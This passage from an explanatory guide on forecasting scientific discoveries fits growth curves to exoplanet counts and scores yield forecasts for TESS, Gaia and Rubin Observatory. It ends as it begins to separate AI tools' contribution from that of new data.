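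## Fit a growth curve and allow for discoveries getting harder

Forecasters can project future discoveries by fitting a curve to the record of past ones and extending it. The main options are an exponential; a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential but slows towards a ceiling; and a staircase, which jumps when a new mission or method delivers results and climbs slowly in between. Each fits part of the exoplanet record, but they lead to very different forecasts.

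The official count comes from the NASA Exoplanet Archive at Caltech. *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program* (Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for inclusion. A planet can have at most 30 times the mass of Jupiter and cannot float free of a star. It must appear in a peer-reviewed paper, with enough follow-up or validation to make a false positive unlikely. The archive removes planets that later turn out to be false positives.

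Astronomers found the first two exoplanets in 1992, around a pulsar, and the first around a Sun-like star in 1995. They had confirmed nearly 90 by 2002 and nearly 800 by 2012, according to the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein. Christiansen and colleagues give 1,819 for 2015, 4,019 for 2019 and 5,000 for March 2022. The count reached 6,000 on 17 September 2025, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Tally of Planets Outside Our Solar System Reaches 6,000* (2025). IPAC, the Caltech centre that hosts the archive, gives 6,445 for October 2026 in *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*.

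### Exponential growth and the choice of years

An exponential curve for the cumulative count N is N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope r. The usual method is therefore to plot the logarithm of the count against the year and fit a straight line. The astronomer Eric Mamajek did this for exoplanets in *Cumulative Number of Exoplanets Discoveries Versus Time* (2016) and found a doubling time of 27.3 months. He extended the line to a million planets around 2034 and called this a "wild extrapolation". The same line gives about 100,000 planets for October 2026, nearly 16 times the actual count.

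The better-known doubling time of 39 months comes from Lund (2021), in *The Existential Threat of Future Exoplanet Discoveries*, an April Fools' paper by a member of the archive's staff. Lund used real data up to 2019 and got

N = 10.25 × 1.24^(year − 1990)

Lund's doubling time is much longer than Mamajek's, mostly because Lund also counted the eight planets of our own solar system. Going from two planets in 1992 to 4,019 in 2019 takes eleven doublings, or one every 30 months. Adding eight to both numbers leaves fewer than nine doublings, or one every 37 months. On a logarithmic scale, small early counts matter as much as large recent ones, so including those eight planets can change the estimated growth rate.

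An exponential is also easy to check. If the total grows at rate r, the number of new planets per year is r times the total. Lund's r is 0.215, so with 6,000 known planets there should be about 1,290 new ones a year. The actual number for the year after September 2025 was about 420.

The table fits an exponential to the first and last counts in each of six periods, then applies that growth rate to the 6,445 planets known in October 2026. The early counts have a year but no month, so the first four rows use whole years.

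| Years fitted | Confirmed planets | New planets per year | Doubling time | Forecast for October 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 90 to 800 | 71 | 3.2 years | 57,000 |
| 2012–2015 | 800 to 1,819 | 340 | 2.5 years | 100,000 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,819 to 4,019 | 550 | 3.5 years | 47,000 |
| 2019–2022 | 4,019 to 5,000 | 330 | 9.5 years | 13,000 |
| March 2022 – September 2025 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 290 | 13 years | 11,000 |
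| September 2025 – October 2026 | 6,000 to 6,445 | 420 | 10 years | 13,000 |

The forecasts differ ninefold, although they all use the same formula and the same kind of count. Growth slowed sharply around 2019, so a forecaster who includes earlier years has to explain why those years are still relevant.

Over a very short period, a single batch of additions can change the estimated growth rate. IPAC's October total includes 70 planets that the NASA Exoplanet Archive added in one week. Ending the period on 11 September 2026, when the archive listed 6,366 planets, would give a doubling time of 11.5 years instead of ten.

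In its announcement, JPL describes the discovery rate as accelerating, noting that the count had reached 5,000 only three years earlier. That is true relative to the field's whole history, since the first 5,000 planets took 30 years. But astronomers found the next 1,000 at about half the yearly rate of 2015–2019. The rate was higher in the most recent year but still below the 2015–2019 level.

### An exoplanet inside the solar system

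*On the Possibility of Discovering Exoplanets within our Solar System* (Paice and Watkins, 1 April 2022) extrapolates the 39-month doubling to the point where astronomers should expect to find an exoplanet inside the solar system. It treats the galaxy as a flat disc and divides the area of the solar system by the area of the disc, which gives each new exoplanet a 1 in 4.7 × 10¹⁵ chance of being inside the solar system. Lund's formula reaches 4.7 × 10¹⁵ planets just after 22:36 UTC on Friday 9 December 2146.

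The joke works because the arithmetic is correct, but the exponential doesn't account for how many planets exist. Jessie Christiansen, the archive's science lead, has estimated that perhaps 100 to 200 billion remain to be found in the galaxy, Scientific American reported. Lund's formula passes that number by about 2100, and by the date of the promised discovery it predicts a catalogue of more than 20,000 times as many planets as the galaxy contains.

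The predicted date is also far less precise than it looks. Lund rounded the yearly growth factor to 1.24, so the fitted value could be anywhere from 1.235 to 1.245, which puts the discovery between 2144 and 2149. Using the growth rate of the past year instead moves the date to about 2430.

The formula had already failed when the parody came out. It gives about 10,600 planets for April 2022, but Paice and Watkins themselves report 4,940 known planets. Comparing a fitted curve with the latest count takes a minute, and it would reveal errors in many serious forecasts too.

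Lund also tried a better curve for the total mass of known planets, one that grows exponentially until October 2012 and linearly after that. Lund rejected it because nothing physical explains the break. But the number of known planets has grown roughly linearly since 2012, by about 400 a year on average, with large jumps along the way.

### A ceiling

The logistic curve is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

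K is the ceiling on the count N, and t₀ is the time when N reaches half of K. The yearly number of discoveries is r × N × (1 − N/K). While N is small compared with K, the last factor is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. The yearly number peaks at t₀ and then declines.

With three counts N₁, N₂ and N₃ at equal intervals, the ceiling follows directly:

K = N₂ × (N₁N₂ + N₂N₃ − 2N₁N₃) / (N₂² − N₁N₃)

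A growth curve fitted to the counts for 2002, 2012 and 2022 (90, 800 and 5,000 planets) has a ceiling of about 13,400. It predicts about 8,400 planets for October 2026, which is 30% too many. A curve fitted to the counts for 2012, 2019 and 2026 (800, 4,019 and 6,445) has a ceiling of only about 6,900. That would leave some 430 planets to find, and astronomers would pass the ceiling in about a year at the present rate. This curve also implies that they should now be finding about 140 planets a year, a third of the real number.

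A logistic fit is weakest at estimating the ceiling, which is what a forecaster most needs from it. Before growth slows, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Once it slows, any pause makes the ceiling look close, even if discoveries are only held up until the next telescope is ready.

Knowing the true number of planets in the galaxy doesn't help much either. With K at 100 billion, the curve would be indistinguishable from an exponential for decades. In practice, the ceiling is the number of planets that present instruments can detect, so a new instrument raises it. Of the first 5,000 planets found, all but about 100 lie within a few thousand light-years of Earth.

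### A staircase of missions

A staircase model adds up the contributions of separate missions:

N(t) = B(t) + Y₁F₁(t) + Y₂F₂(t) + …

B is the steady supply from many small programmes. Each Y is the number of planets a mission will eventually yield, and each F, which rises from zero to one, is the share of them that astronomers have confirmed by time t.

Most known planets come from a few steps of this kind. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, watched for the slight dimming of a star when a planet crosses in front of it. According to the archive, it found 2,787 of the 6,366 planets known in September 2026. Its second phase, K2, added 549, and TESS, a NASA telescope that has used the same method across the whole sky since 2018, added 936. The remaining 2,094 came from all other searches.

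The steps are steeper than the mission dates suggest because astronomers announced many of the planets in batches. They announced 715 in February 2014, according to NASA's *Exoplanet Discoveries* (2014), all in systems with several candidates around the same star, where false alarms are much less likely. They announced another 1,284 in May 2016, according to PBS's *NASA's Kepler mission doubles tally of exoplanets by weeding out impostors* (2016). Those two announcements account for almost a third of all the planets known today. Live Science's *It's official* puts the total for 2016, a record year, at nearly 1,500, most of which came from the May announcement.

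The 2016 step is especially relevant to a forecast about cheap data processing because it came from better analysis of existing data and candidates. A new program calculated how likely each signal was to come from a planet rather than from something that mimics one, such as a pair of stars eclipsing each other. The Earth and space science magazine Eos reported that the program needed a few minutes of computing per candidate and no follow-up observations. It produced the largest batch of planets up to then by working through a backlog, so a forecaster who extended the slope of 2016 would have been badly wrong.

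Kepler stopped observing in 2018, but people are still searching its data. Christiansen and colleagues count 70 planets newly confirmed from Kepler observations in 2023. The NASA Exoplanet Archive still lists 1,977 unconfirmed Kepler candidates, and confirming them all at that pace would take 28 years. Depending on how many of these are real, astronomers have so far confirmed between 59% and 100% of the planets among Kepler's candidates. For TESS, which has 4,835 unconfirmed candidates, the lower limit is 16%.

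When a count grows in steps, a forecaster has to list the coming missions and estimate what each will find and how quickly people will confirm it. Christiansen and colleagues do all of this except estimate the speed of confirmation. They speak of continued exponential growth, but their projection for the next decade adds up the predicted yields of particular missions, including tens of thousands of planets from the European Gaia telescope. The total is more than 200,000. If the count reached that total by 2035, it would have doubled about every two years, a rate that a forecaster could not have predicted from its recent growth.

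Of the three curves, the staircase describes this record best, and it explains why the other two fail. The exponential assumed that Kepler's success would continue indefinitely, while the logistic assumed that the lull after Kepler meant the field was running out of discoveries. However, the staircase is harder for forecasters to use, and it cannot predict a mission or method that nobody has planned.

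### Output as effort times ease

Within each step, discoveries usually become harder because people tend to find the large, bright, easy things first. The first asteroid discovered was so large that astronomers initially took it for a planet.

Samuel Arbesman (2010), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, turned this into a model. The number of discoveries per year, D, is scientific output O multiplied by ease E:

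D(t) = O(t) × E(t)

Output, which here stands for scientists' effort, follows a logistic curve, K / (1 + A × e^(−r_O × t)). Ease declines exponentially, as e^(−r_E × t). Arbesman describes ease as proportional to the share of effort that leads to a new discovery.

Ease of discovery is hard to observe, so Arbesman used size as a proxy. For asteroids (minor planets), he used the average diameter of those discovered each year, and for mammals, the average body mass of newly described species. For chemical elements, he used one divided by atomic weight, because heavy elements are rarer and less stable than light ones.

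| Field | Years | Decline in ease per year | Time to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 0.75% | 93 years | 35% |

Despite this decline, people went on describing about 250 mammal species and finding about four elements per decade, and the number of known asteroids grew almost exponentially. In the model this means that effort grew fast enough to compensate. The growth rate of discovery is

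r_O × (1 − O/K) − r_E

Suppose effort grows by 5% a year at first and ease falls by 2.5% a year. While effort is far below its ceiling, discoveries grow by 2.5% a year and double every 28 years, instead of every 14 if ease stayed constant. When effort reaches half its ceiling, it is growing by only 2.5% a year, just enough to offset the fall in ease, so discoveries stop growing. After that, discoveries decline even though effort keeps rising.

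The idea is sound, but the measured rates need careful interpretation. The rates for asteroids and mammals are almost identical, but the asteroid rate is based on diameter and the mammal rate on mass. Mass grows with the cube of diameter, so measuring asteroids by mass would make their ease of discovery fall roughly three times as fast. Arbesman also concedes that the trend may partly reflect what remains to be found, since most mammals are small. Average size can also fall because instruments have improved. When a new detector reveals smaller asteroids, the average diameter drops, so discovery appears to be getting harder even though small asteroids have become easier to find. A new generation of surveys can far more than offset a decline of 2.5% a year, as the tenfold jump in asteroid discoveries in the late 1990s shows.

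In testing the model, Arbesman also mistakenly fits D, which he defines as discoveries per year, to the cumulative number of mammal species. The formula eventually declines, which a cumulative count of this kind should not do. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model.

It is still useful for estimating how long a gain in search effort will last. If AI tools gave a one-time tenfold increase in effective effort, and ease kept falling by 2.5% a year, the gain would take 92 years to wear off (ln 10 / 0.025). In a fixed set of data it could wear off much sooner. Kepler's data yielded at least 1,284 confirmed planets in 2016 and 70 in 2023, an 18-fold fall in seven years. At that rate, a tenfold gain would wear off in five and a half years. Ease itself must have fallen more slowly than this, because some of the drop came from astronomers turning to TESS and the 2016 figure included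 a large backlog. But a forecast for an archive that receives no new data should still use a rate closer to Kepler's than to the one from two centuries of asteroid discoveries.

### First-rate results and the logarithm of effort

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the problem is more general. Routine results can keep pace with effort while important ones fall behind. In Rescher's formula, the number of first-rate results F grows with the logarithm of the total output Q:

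F = c × log Q

The next paper is then expected to add c/Q, which is inversely proportional to the amount already published. The formula has the same form as the one for the record of new phenomena in radio astronomy, so exponential growth in output again produces first-rate results only at a constant rate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Nicholas Rescher* gives the same law for how knowledge grows with information.

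Unlike the logistic curve, this law has no upper limit. Rescher thought that science would never run out of questions, because each answer makes at least one new question possible. But each further step of the same size requires multiplying the effort again.

Evidence for the exact formula is mixed. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithm fit well except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root seemed to fit better. High-quality work grew more slowly than total output, as Rescher expected, but the relation between the number of researchers and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing.

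The choice between a logarithm and a square root greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 papers, and automation brings the total to 100,000. The number of first-rate results then rises by 67% under the logarithmic law, from 3c to 5c, and tenfold under the square-root law. Wagner-Döbler's result suggests that a young field may get the larger gain, at least for a while, but that nobody should assume it for an old one.

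### Estimating how much is left

Forecasters would have an easier time with ceilings if they could estimate the total directly. Biologists do this for animals with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Astronomers can do the same with two independent searches of the same data:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of objects that each search finds, and m is the number that both find. Suppose one program finds 400 planets in a set of observations, a second finds 300 in the same observations, and 200 are on both lists. The second program found half of the first one's planets, so its completeness is probably about 50%. Its 300 planets should then be about half of the total, so the total is about 600. The two programs together found 500 different planets, so about 100 remain to be found.

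This calculation assumes that every planet is equally easy to find, and the error can be large if that is false. Suppose the data contain 300 easy planets and 300 hard ones, and each program finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each program then finds 300 planets, and on average 246 of them are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 366, which would leave only about 12 planets to find, when 246 actually remain. Two machine-learning searches trained on the same known planets would probably miss many of the same planets in this way. False positives instead raise the estimate, because each program tends to make its own mistakes, which add to the separate lists without adding to the overlap.

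Harwit applied the same logic to his list of 43 cosmic phenomena, treating each kind of observation as a separate search. The larger the share of phenomena that astronomers had found independently in two ways, such as by visible light and by radio, the fewer would remain undiscovered.

A simple version of this calculation assumes that discoveries happen at random and that every phenomenon is equally likely to be found. The expected number of phenomena that nobody has seen is then

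unseen ≈ (number found once)² / (2 × number found twice)

If astronomers had found 7 of the 43 phenomena twice and 36 once, the estimated total would be about 136, with about 93 still unseen. If they had found 14 twice and 29 once, the estimated total would be 73, with 30 unseen. Reclassifying seven phenomena therefore nearly halves the estimate, and deciding whether a second discovery was independent is a matter of judgment. Optical astronomers point their telescopes at strange things that radio astronomers have announced, which inflates the number found twice and makes the estimate too low. Phenomena that show up in only one kind of observation reduce that number and make the estimate too high.

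The method also misses phenomena that none of the searches could detect. Harwit's estimate therefore suggests that many phenomena remained to be found with the kinds of observation he considered, but it is too uncertain to serve as the ceiling of a growth curve.

### A forecast with a date

Few people have used curves like these to predict the date of a particular discovery. In *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet*, Arbesman and Laughlin (2010) used one to predict that a planet with about Earth's mass would be discovered in early May 2011.

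They gave each of 370 known planets a habitability score from 0 to 1. To get it, they multiplied two temperature scores, calculated for two distances from the star, by a mass score. A planet scored well if its nominal temperature was within 75 degrees of 50 °C and its mass was close to Earth's. They then took the best score from each year and fitted a logistic curve, because they expected the record to climb towards 1 as astronomers improved.

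They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with planets drawn at random from the list. For planets where only the minimum mass was known, they also drew a random orbital tilt. The median discovery date was early May 2011. The chance of a discovery was two-thirds by the end of 2013 and 75% by 2020, but it did not reach 95% until 2264.

The calculation was based on very little data. Most of the planets scored zero, and the highest score, for Gliese 581 d, was about 0.01, so the predicted rise from there to 1 depended almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Narrowing the accepted temperature range moved the predicted date to May 2010, before Arbesman and Laughlin downloaded their data. They still called an error of a month in either direction reasonable, even though their own calculation gave a one-third chance that the discovery would come after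 2013.

In April 2014, astronomers announced the first Earth-size planet in a habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where liquid water could exist. The planet, Kepler-186f, is about 10% wider than Earth. If Kepler-186f counts as the predicted discovery, it came almost three years later than forecast, 46 months after the June 2010 data instead of 11.

The probabilities did somewhat better than the headline date. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two-thirds chance of a discovery by the end of 2013 scores 0.44, which is worse than a coin toss. The 75% chance by 2020 scores 0.06, which is good. Arbesman and Laughlin also tried their method on only the planets found by the dimming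 of their stars, and it produced no clear date. This made them doubt that Kepler would make the discovery. Kepler did make it, but they could not have seen that in the habitability scores of earlier planets.

Whether the forecast was right depends on how the discovery is defined. Some researchers already considered Gliese 581 d potentially habitable in 2010, so by their definition the discovery came before the forecast. Arbesman and Laughlin disagreed because the planet has at least seven times Earth's mass and could resemble Neptune more than Earth. But the title of their paper specifies a mass similar to Earth's, and the April 2014 announcement of Kepler-186f established only that planet's size. Someone applying the definition strictly could therefore argue that this announcement did not settle the question either.

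The archive's count of habitable planets depends heavily on the definition of "habitable". It currently lists 361 candidates and confirmed planets in Kepler's field under a broad definition of the habitable zone that accepts planets of any size. Narrowing the range of starlight and limiting the size to 1.25 times Earth's radius leaves 23 candidates.

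## Estimate what new telescopes will find

A staircase forecast needs a number for each step, but a new telescope has no record to base one on. Astronomers instead use a yield simulation, which estimates what an instrument will find from how common the objects are and how well it can detect them. They often publish these estimates years before the data arrive, so their accuracy can later be checked.

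### The basic calculation

Kepler and TESS look for transits, in which a planet dims its star by crossing in front of it. For a telescope of this kind, the expected number of discoveries is

planets found = stars observed × planets per star × chance of alignment × chance of detection

Suppose the telescope observes 100,000 stars and 1% of them have the kind of planet astronomers want. In 10% of those systems, the orbit is tilted so that the planet passes in front of the star as seen from Earth, and the software detects half of these planets. The forecast is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 planets.

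The number of stars comes from a catalogue, and the number of planets per star comes from earlier surveys, corrected for the planets they missed. The chance that a small planet on a circular orbit is aligned to transit is the star's radius divided by the orbit's radius. This is 10% for a planet ten stellar radii out and about 0.5% for a planet as far from a Sun-like star as Earth is from the Sun. To measure the chance of detection, astronomers add artificial planets to real or simulated data and count how many the software recovers.

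Because the factors multiply, so do their errors.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars observed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets per star | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of alignment | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Chance of detection | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Planets found | 16 | 50 | 143 |

No single factor in this invented example varies more than fourfold, but the forecast varies ninefold. That range is the worst case, since independent errors rarely all push the forecast in the same direction. The usual way to combine them is to add the squares of the fractional errors and take the square root. With errors of 40% in planets per star, 10% in alignment and 30% in detection, the combined error is √(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09), or 51%, so the forecast is about 50 ± 25. Halving the error in detection would reduce the total only to 44%, while halving the error in planets per star would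 reduce it to 37%, so it makes sense to work on the largest error first.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when every average is right. Suppose a telescope surveys 10,000 stars, half bright and half faint, and detects 90% of the planets around bright stars but only 10% of those around faint ones. If 0.4% of the bright stars and 1.6% of the faint ones have a planet, then on average 1% of stars have one and the detection chance is 50%, which gives an estimate of 50 planets. But the telescope would find 18 planets around bright stars and 8 around faint ones, a total of only 26, because most of the planets orbit faint stars, where it usually misses them.

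Astronomers estimate what a survey will find by simulating it star by star. The program takes a star from a real or model catalogue, randomly assigns it planets according to measured frequencies, and tilts each orbit at random. It then calculates each planet's signal, compares it with the instrument's noise, and determines whether the search would have found the planet. Doing this for every star gives one possible outcome of the survey, so astronomers repeat the simulation many times to get a range of outcomes.

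### Scoring the forecasts for TESS

Sullivan and colleagues (2015) made the best-known pre-launch forecast for TESS in *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite*. They expected about 1,700 planets from 200,000 selected stars in the two-year main mission. Barclay, Pepper and Quintana (2018), in *A Revised Exoplanet Yield from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite*, replaced the earlier paper's simulated galaxy with a catalogue of real stars. The forecast for the selected stars fell by about a quarter, to 1,250, but the forecast for planets less than twice Earth's size fell by more than half, from 556 to 250.

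TESS also records the rest of its field of view, but less often. Barclay and colleagues expected those images to reveal about 3,100 more planets around bright dwarf stars and over 10,000 around fainter ones. Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) could draw on several years of real data for *Predicting the Exoplanet Yield of the TESS Prime and Extended Missions through Years 1–7*. They simulated 9.4 million stars and estimated that 4,719 planets should be detectable in the first two years and 12,519 in seven.

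By October 2026, after more than eight years of observations, astronomers had discovered more than 1,000 planets with TESS data, according to IPAC. The 2018 forecast of 1,250 for the selected stars looks closest, but this is a coincidence because it covered only two years and a small fraction of the stars searched since. The number confirmed so far is about 8% of the forecast of 12,519.

Including unconfirmed candidates makes the comparison fairer, though still loose. The NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 4,835 of them in September. Adding the 936 planets confirmed by then gives 5,771, or 46% of the seven-year forecast if every candidate is real. Some candidates are not real, but the data may also contain many detectable planets around faint stars that nobody has flagged yet. The simulations estimate how many planets a good search could detect, while the catalogue counts only those that people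 have searched for, found and confirmed. Using a yield simulation to forecast the catalogue therefore also requires a model of how quickly people find and confirm planets.

### How many planets Gaia should find

Gaia, a space telescope of the European Space Agency (ESA), measured the positions of stars for more than ten years. It can reveal a planet because the planet's gravity pulls its star around in a small orbit. Seen from Earth, the star wobbles by an angle

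α ≈ (m / M) × (a / r)

where m is the planet's mass, M the star's mass, a the radius of the planet's orbit and r the distance to the star. The alignment factor nearly disappears, since the star wobbles whatever the tilt of the orbit. But the angles are tiny. A planet of Jupiter's mass, as far from a Sun-like star as Earth is from the Sun, moves a star 33 light-years away by about 95 microarcseconds. A microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond, and there are 3,600 arcseconds in a degree.

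Lammers and Winn (2025), in *On the Exoplanet Yield of Gaia Astrometry*, based their forecast on a model of the nearby stars, the measured frequency of giant planets and Gaia's actual precision. For all but the faintest stars they considered, a single measurement has an error of about 54 microarcseconds. In the simpler of their two models, Gaia detects a planet in the fourth data release, which covers five and a half years, if its star's wobble is at least 1.5 times this error. The threshold falls to 1.0 times in the fifth release, which covers ten and a half years, because more measurements make a weak wobble easier to establish. A planet of five Jupiter masses orbiting a Sun-like star at twice Earth's distance from the Sun would be detectable out to about 380 light-years in the fourth release and 580 in the fifth.

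Orbits must also be short, because when Gaia has observed only part of an orbit, the curve is hard to distinguish from the star's ordinary drift across the sky. Lammers and Winn therefore set the longest detectable period at 4.0 years for the fourth data release and 9.5 years for the fifth.

The forecast is 7,500 ± 2,100 planets in the fourth release and 120,000 ± 22,000 in the fifth. Doubling the observing time multiplies the yield by 16, and a rough calculation shows why. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 1.5 lets Gaia detect the same planet 1.5 times as far away, and so search 3.4 times the volume of space. Wider orbits produce larger wobbles, which are visible from farther away. The volume grows with the square of the longest period, so extending that period from 4.0 to 9.5 years contributes another factor of 5.6. Together the two factors give 19, which is surprisingly close to the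 full result given that the calculation assumes stars are spread evenly through space and giant planets are equally common across the relevant range of orbits.

The same paper summarises earlier forecasts, by Perryman and colleagues in 2001 and 2014 and by Casertano and colleagues in 2008.

| Forecast | Planets from about five years | Planets from about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Perryman and colleagues, 2001 | 30,000 | – |
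| Casertano and colleagues, 2008 | 8,000 | – |
| Perryman and colleagues, 2014 | 21,000 | 70,000 |
| Lammers and Winn, 2025 | 7,500 ± 2,100 | 120,000 ± 22,000 |

The forecasts for five years differ fourfold. The 2014 and 2025 figures differ by more than six times the stated error, which suggests that such errors cover only the uncertainties the modelers thought to include. Lammers and Winn say the largest of these in their own forecast is how common giant planets are.

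The 2008 forecast by Casertano and colleagues almost matches the latest one, but this should worry forecasters because the match depends on two choices with offsetting effects. The team considered only fairly bright, Sun-like stars within about 650 light-years, which lowered their total. They also assumed a precision several times better than Gaia achieved, which raised it.

The total also depends on the standard of evidence. If astronomers count only planets whose mass and period Gaia can measure to better than 20%, the forecast for the fourth release drops from 7,500 to about 1,900.

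### What the fourth Gaia release contains

ESA published Gaia's fourth data release on 2 December 2026. It covers observations from 25 July 2014 to 20 January 2020 (Gough, *Gaia's Newest Data Release Cements Its Status As A "Discovery Machine"*, 2026). It includes about 2.8 billion objects and, for the first time, all of their individual measurements (Max Planck Institute for Astronomy, *A Bonanza for Astronomy*, 2026). Astronomers outside the Gaia team can therefore fit their own orbits to any of these stars.

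ESA reports "thousands of new possible exoplanets" in *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* but gives no exact total. The official list is in a separate paper, *The Exoplanet Candidate Catalogue*, listed in ESA's *Gaia DR4 papers*. Sahlmann and colleagues give more precise figures in a summary republished by Cowing (2026) in *Gaia Data Release 4*. Their software produced 150,830 orbits, mostly of stars with a single companion, and roughly 1% of the companions are light enough to be planets. That makes about 1,500, including many giant planets that astronomers already knew. The new ones form the basis of the candidate catalogue.

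In a separate search, Binnenfeld and colleagues looked for transits in Gaia's brightness measurements (*Gaia Data Release 4*, summary republished by Cowing, 2026). They started with 448 signals that matched no published candidate, rejected 86 and kept 362. TESS data show repeated dimming at the positions of 155 of these, and for 52 the period agrees with Gaia's to within 0.1%. These matches support the candidates, but an eclipsing pair of stars can also dim repeatedly.

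The roughly 1,500 candidates are a fifth of the 7,500 planets that Lammers and Winn forecast. The number is also within the error range of the 1,900 planets they expected to be well measured. The first official search may have picked out mainly the clearest cases, or the match may be a coincidence. The comparison can't yet show whether the forecast is right, because the forecast counts real planets that an orbit search of the full measurements could detect, while the candidates come from the Gaia team's own processing. Other astronomers have had the measurements for only a few days.

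Some of the candidates will also be double stars. When two stars of nearly equal mass and brightness orbit too closely for Gaia to separate them, Gaia measures the centre of their combined light. This point barely moves, so the pair can look like one star with a planet. *Preparing for the Gaia DR4 Epochalypse* (2026) calls these pairs the expected main source of false positives. Lammers and Winn estimate that real planets will outnumber them by at least five to one overall, but that about half of the apparent planets on small orbits around the faint red stars called M dwarfs will be false.

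The third release, with 34 months of data, provides some evidence on this. *Detecting Solar System Analogs through Joint Radial Velocity/Astrometric Surveys* (2023) describes a search that found 17 planetary-mass candidates, nine of which had been validated. In *Love Is in The Air* (2026), astronomers followed up six other candidates with CARMENES, a spectrograph that measures how fast a star moves towards or away from Earth. Five had a companion too light to be a star, and the sixth was a pair of nearly equal stars. Five out of six matches the forecast of five to one, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 36% to over 99%. The five may not all be planets either, since the follow-up allowed for brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to shine like normal stars.

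Even agreement on an orbit's period may not be enough to confirm a planet. *Gaia-4b and 5b* (2024) describes HIP 66074b, where Gaia and follow-up measurements both fit a planet on a 300-day orbit, but the star's speed varied 15 times less than the orbit fitted to Gaia's data implied. The same paper announced Gaia-4b, apparently the first planet discovered from a valid Gaia orbit. Most of the planets in the forecast take years to orbit their stars, so checking many of them will be slow.

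Gaia had previously found three dormant black holes, each in orbit with a star. Dormant black holes are not swallowing gas, so they give off little light, and astronomers detect them from the companion star's motion. Župić (2026), in *Gaia Data Release 4*, lists 26 high-confidence cases, 23 of them new. The list includes only unseen objects heavier than five Suns and more than twice as heavy as the visible star, which rules out ordinary stars. Twenty of the 26 orbits take about 600 to 3,000 days. The third release covered only about 1,000 days, so the fourth release's longer record probably explains much of the increase.

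One of the black holes is about 650 light-years away. Most of the others are five to ten times farther, but Gough calls this one the most distant ever detected. Forecasters who use news reports to score forecasts will pick up errors like this.

### What Rubin should find and what it has found so far

Rubin Observatory began its ten-year survey on 30 June 2026. Each image covers an area of sky as large as 45 full Moons, and NSF, the US science agency that co-funds the observatory, says the camera takes about a thousand images a night. NSF expects the survey to reveal millions of supernovae and millions of new asteroids and comets. It also expects up to seven million alerts a night, fewer than the ten million astronomers have often used for planning.

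Rubin's seven million alerts a night will yield far fewer discoveries, because a variable star or asteroid can trigger a new alert every time Rubin photographs it. The most detailed forecast for the solar system, *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander et al., 2025), gives an idea of the ratio. It predicts 1.1 billion observations of about 5.4 million objects, or roughly 200 for each.

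Kurlander and colleagues simulate a model population of asteroids instead of stars and planets. Their simulation moves each asteroid along its orbit, works out which of Rubin's planned exposures would contain it, and checks whether it would be bright enough to detect. The search software must then link the separate detections into one track, which normally requires two detections on each of three nights within about two weeks. They forecast that by the end of the survey, astronomers will know of 5.09 million asteroids in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, 127,000 near-Earth objects and 37,000 objects beyond Neptune. These totals are four to nine times the numbers known at the time of the forecast.

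The timing of the discoveries matters as much as the total. In this simulation, Rubin makes about 70% of its main-belt discoveries in the first two years, an average of 35% a year, compared with less than 4% a year over the other eight. The discovery rate would rise steeply in 2026 and 2027 and then fall about ninefold, even though the telescope and software stay the same.

Early results suggest that Rubin Observatory can find new objects quickly, but they don't yet test the forecast. When it released its first images in June 2025, the observatory reported 2,104 new asteroids from about ten hours of observing. Extrapolating that rate to a year would be misleading, because asteroids are concentrated near the plane of the planets' orbits, so the count depends on where the telescope points. The main survey has been running for only five months, and some asteroids already in its images will need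 more detections before astronomers can calculate their orbits.

The most prominent find so far is 2026 ED138, an object beyond Pluto that may be among the largest in that region. SLAC, the US national laboratory that helped build Rubin's camera, described it in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026). Rubin photographed the object between 4 March and 11 July 2026, mostly before the survey began, and the Minor Planet Center announced it on 27 October. Matthew Holman, who found it, works on improving the algorithms that search Rubin's images for distant moving objects. New images, better algorithms and an experienced person all contributed, but one case can't show how much each mattered.

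The gap between the number forecast and the number catalogued will probably be wider for supernovae than for asteroids. Astronomers can confirm an asteroid from Rubin's own repeated images, but they usually need a spectrum from another telescope to confirm a supernova, and there will be far too little telescope time to take millions of spectra. A forecast of "millions of supernovae" is best read as a forecast of candidates, many of which astronomers will classify only from their changing brightness.

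### Separate the effect of new data from that of AI

Gaia's fourth release and Rubin's survey arrived in the same year, while AI tools were improving quickly. Counts of several kinds of object are likely to jump after 2026. To separate AI's contribution from that of the new data, a forecaster needs to estimate how many objects the older software would have found in the same data. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of discoveries per year.

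| | Older software | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 100 | 120 |
| New data | 800 | 1,000 |

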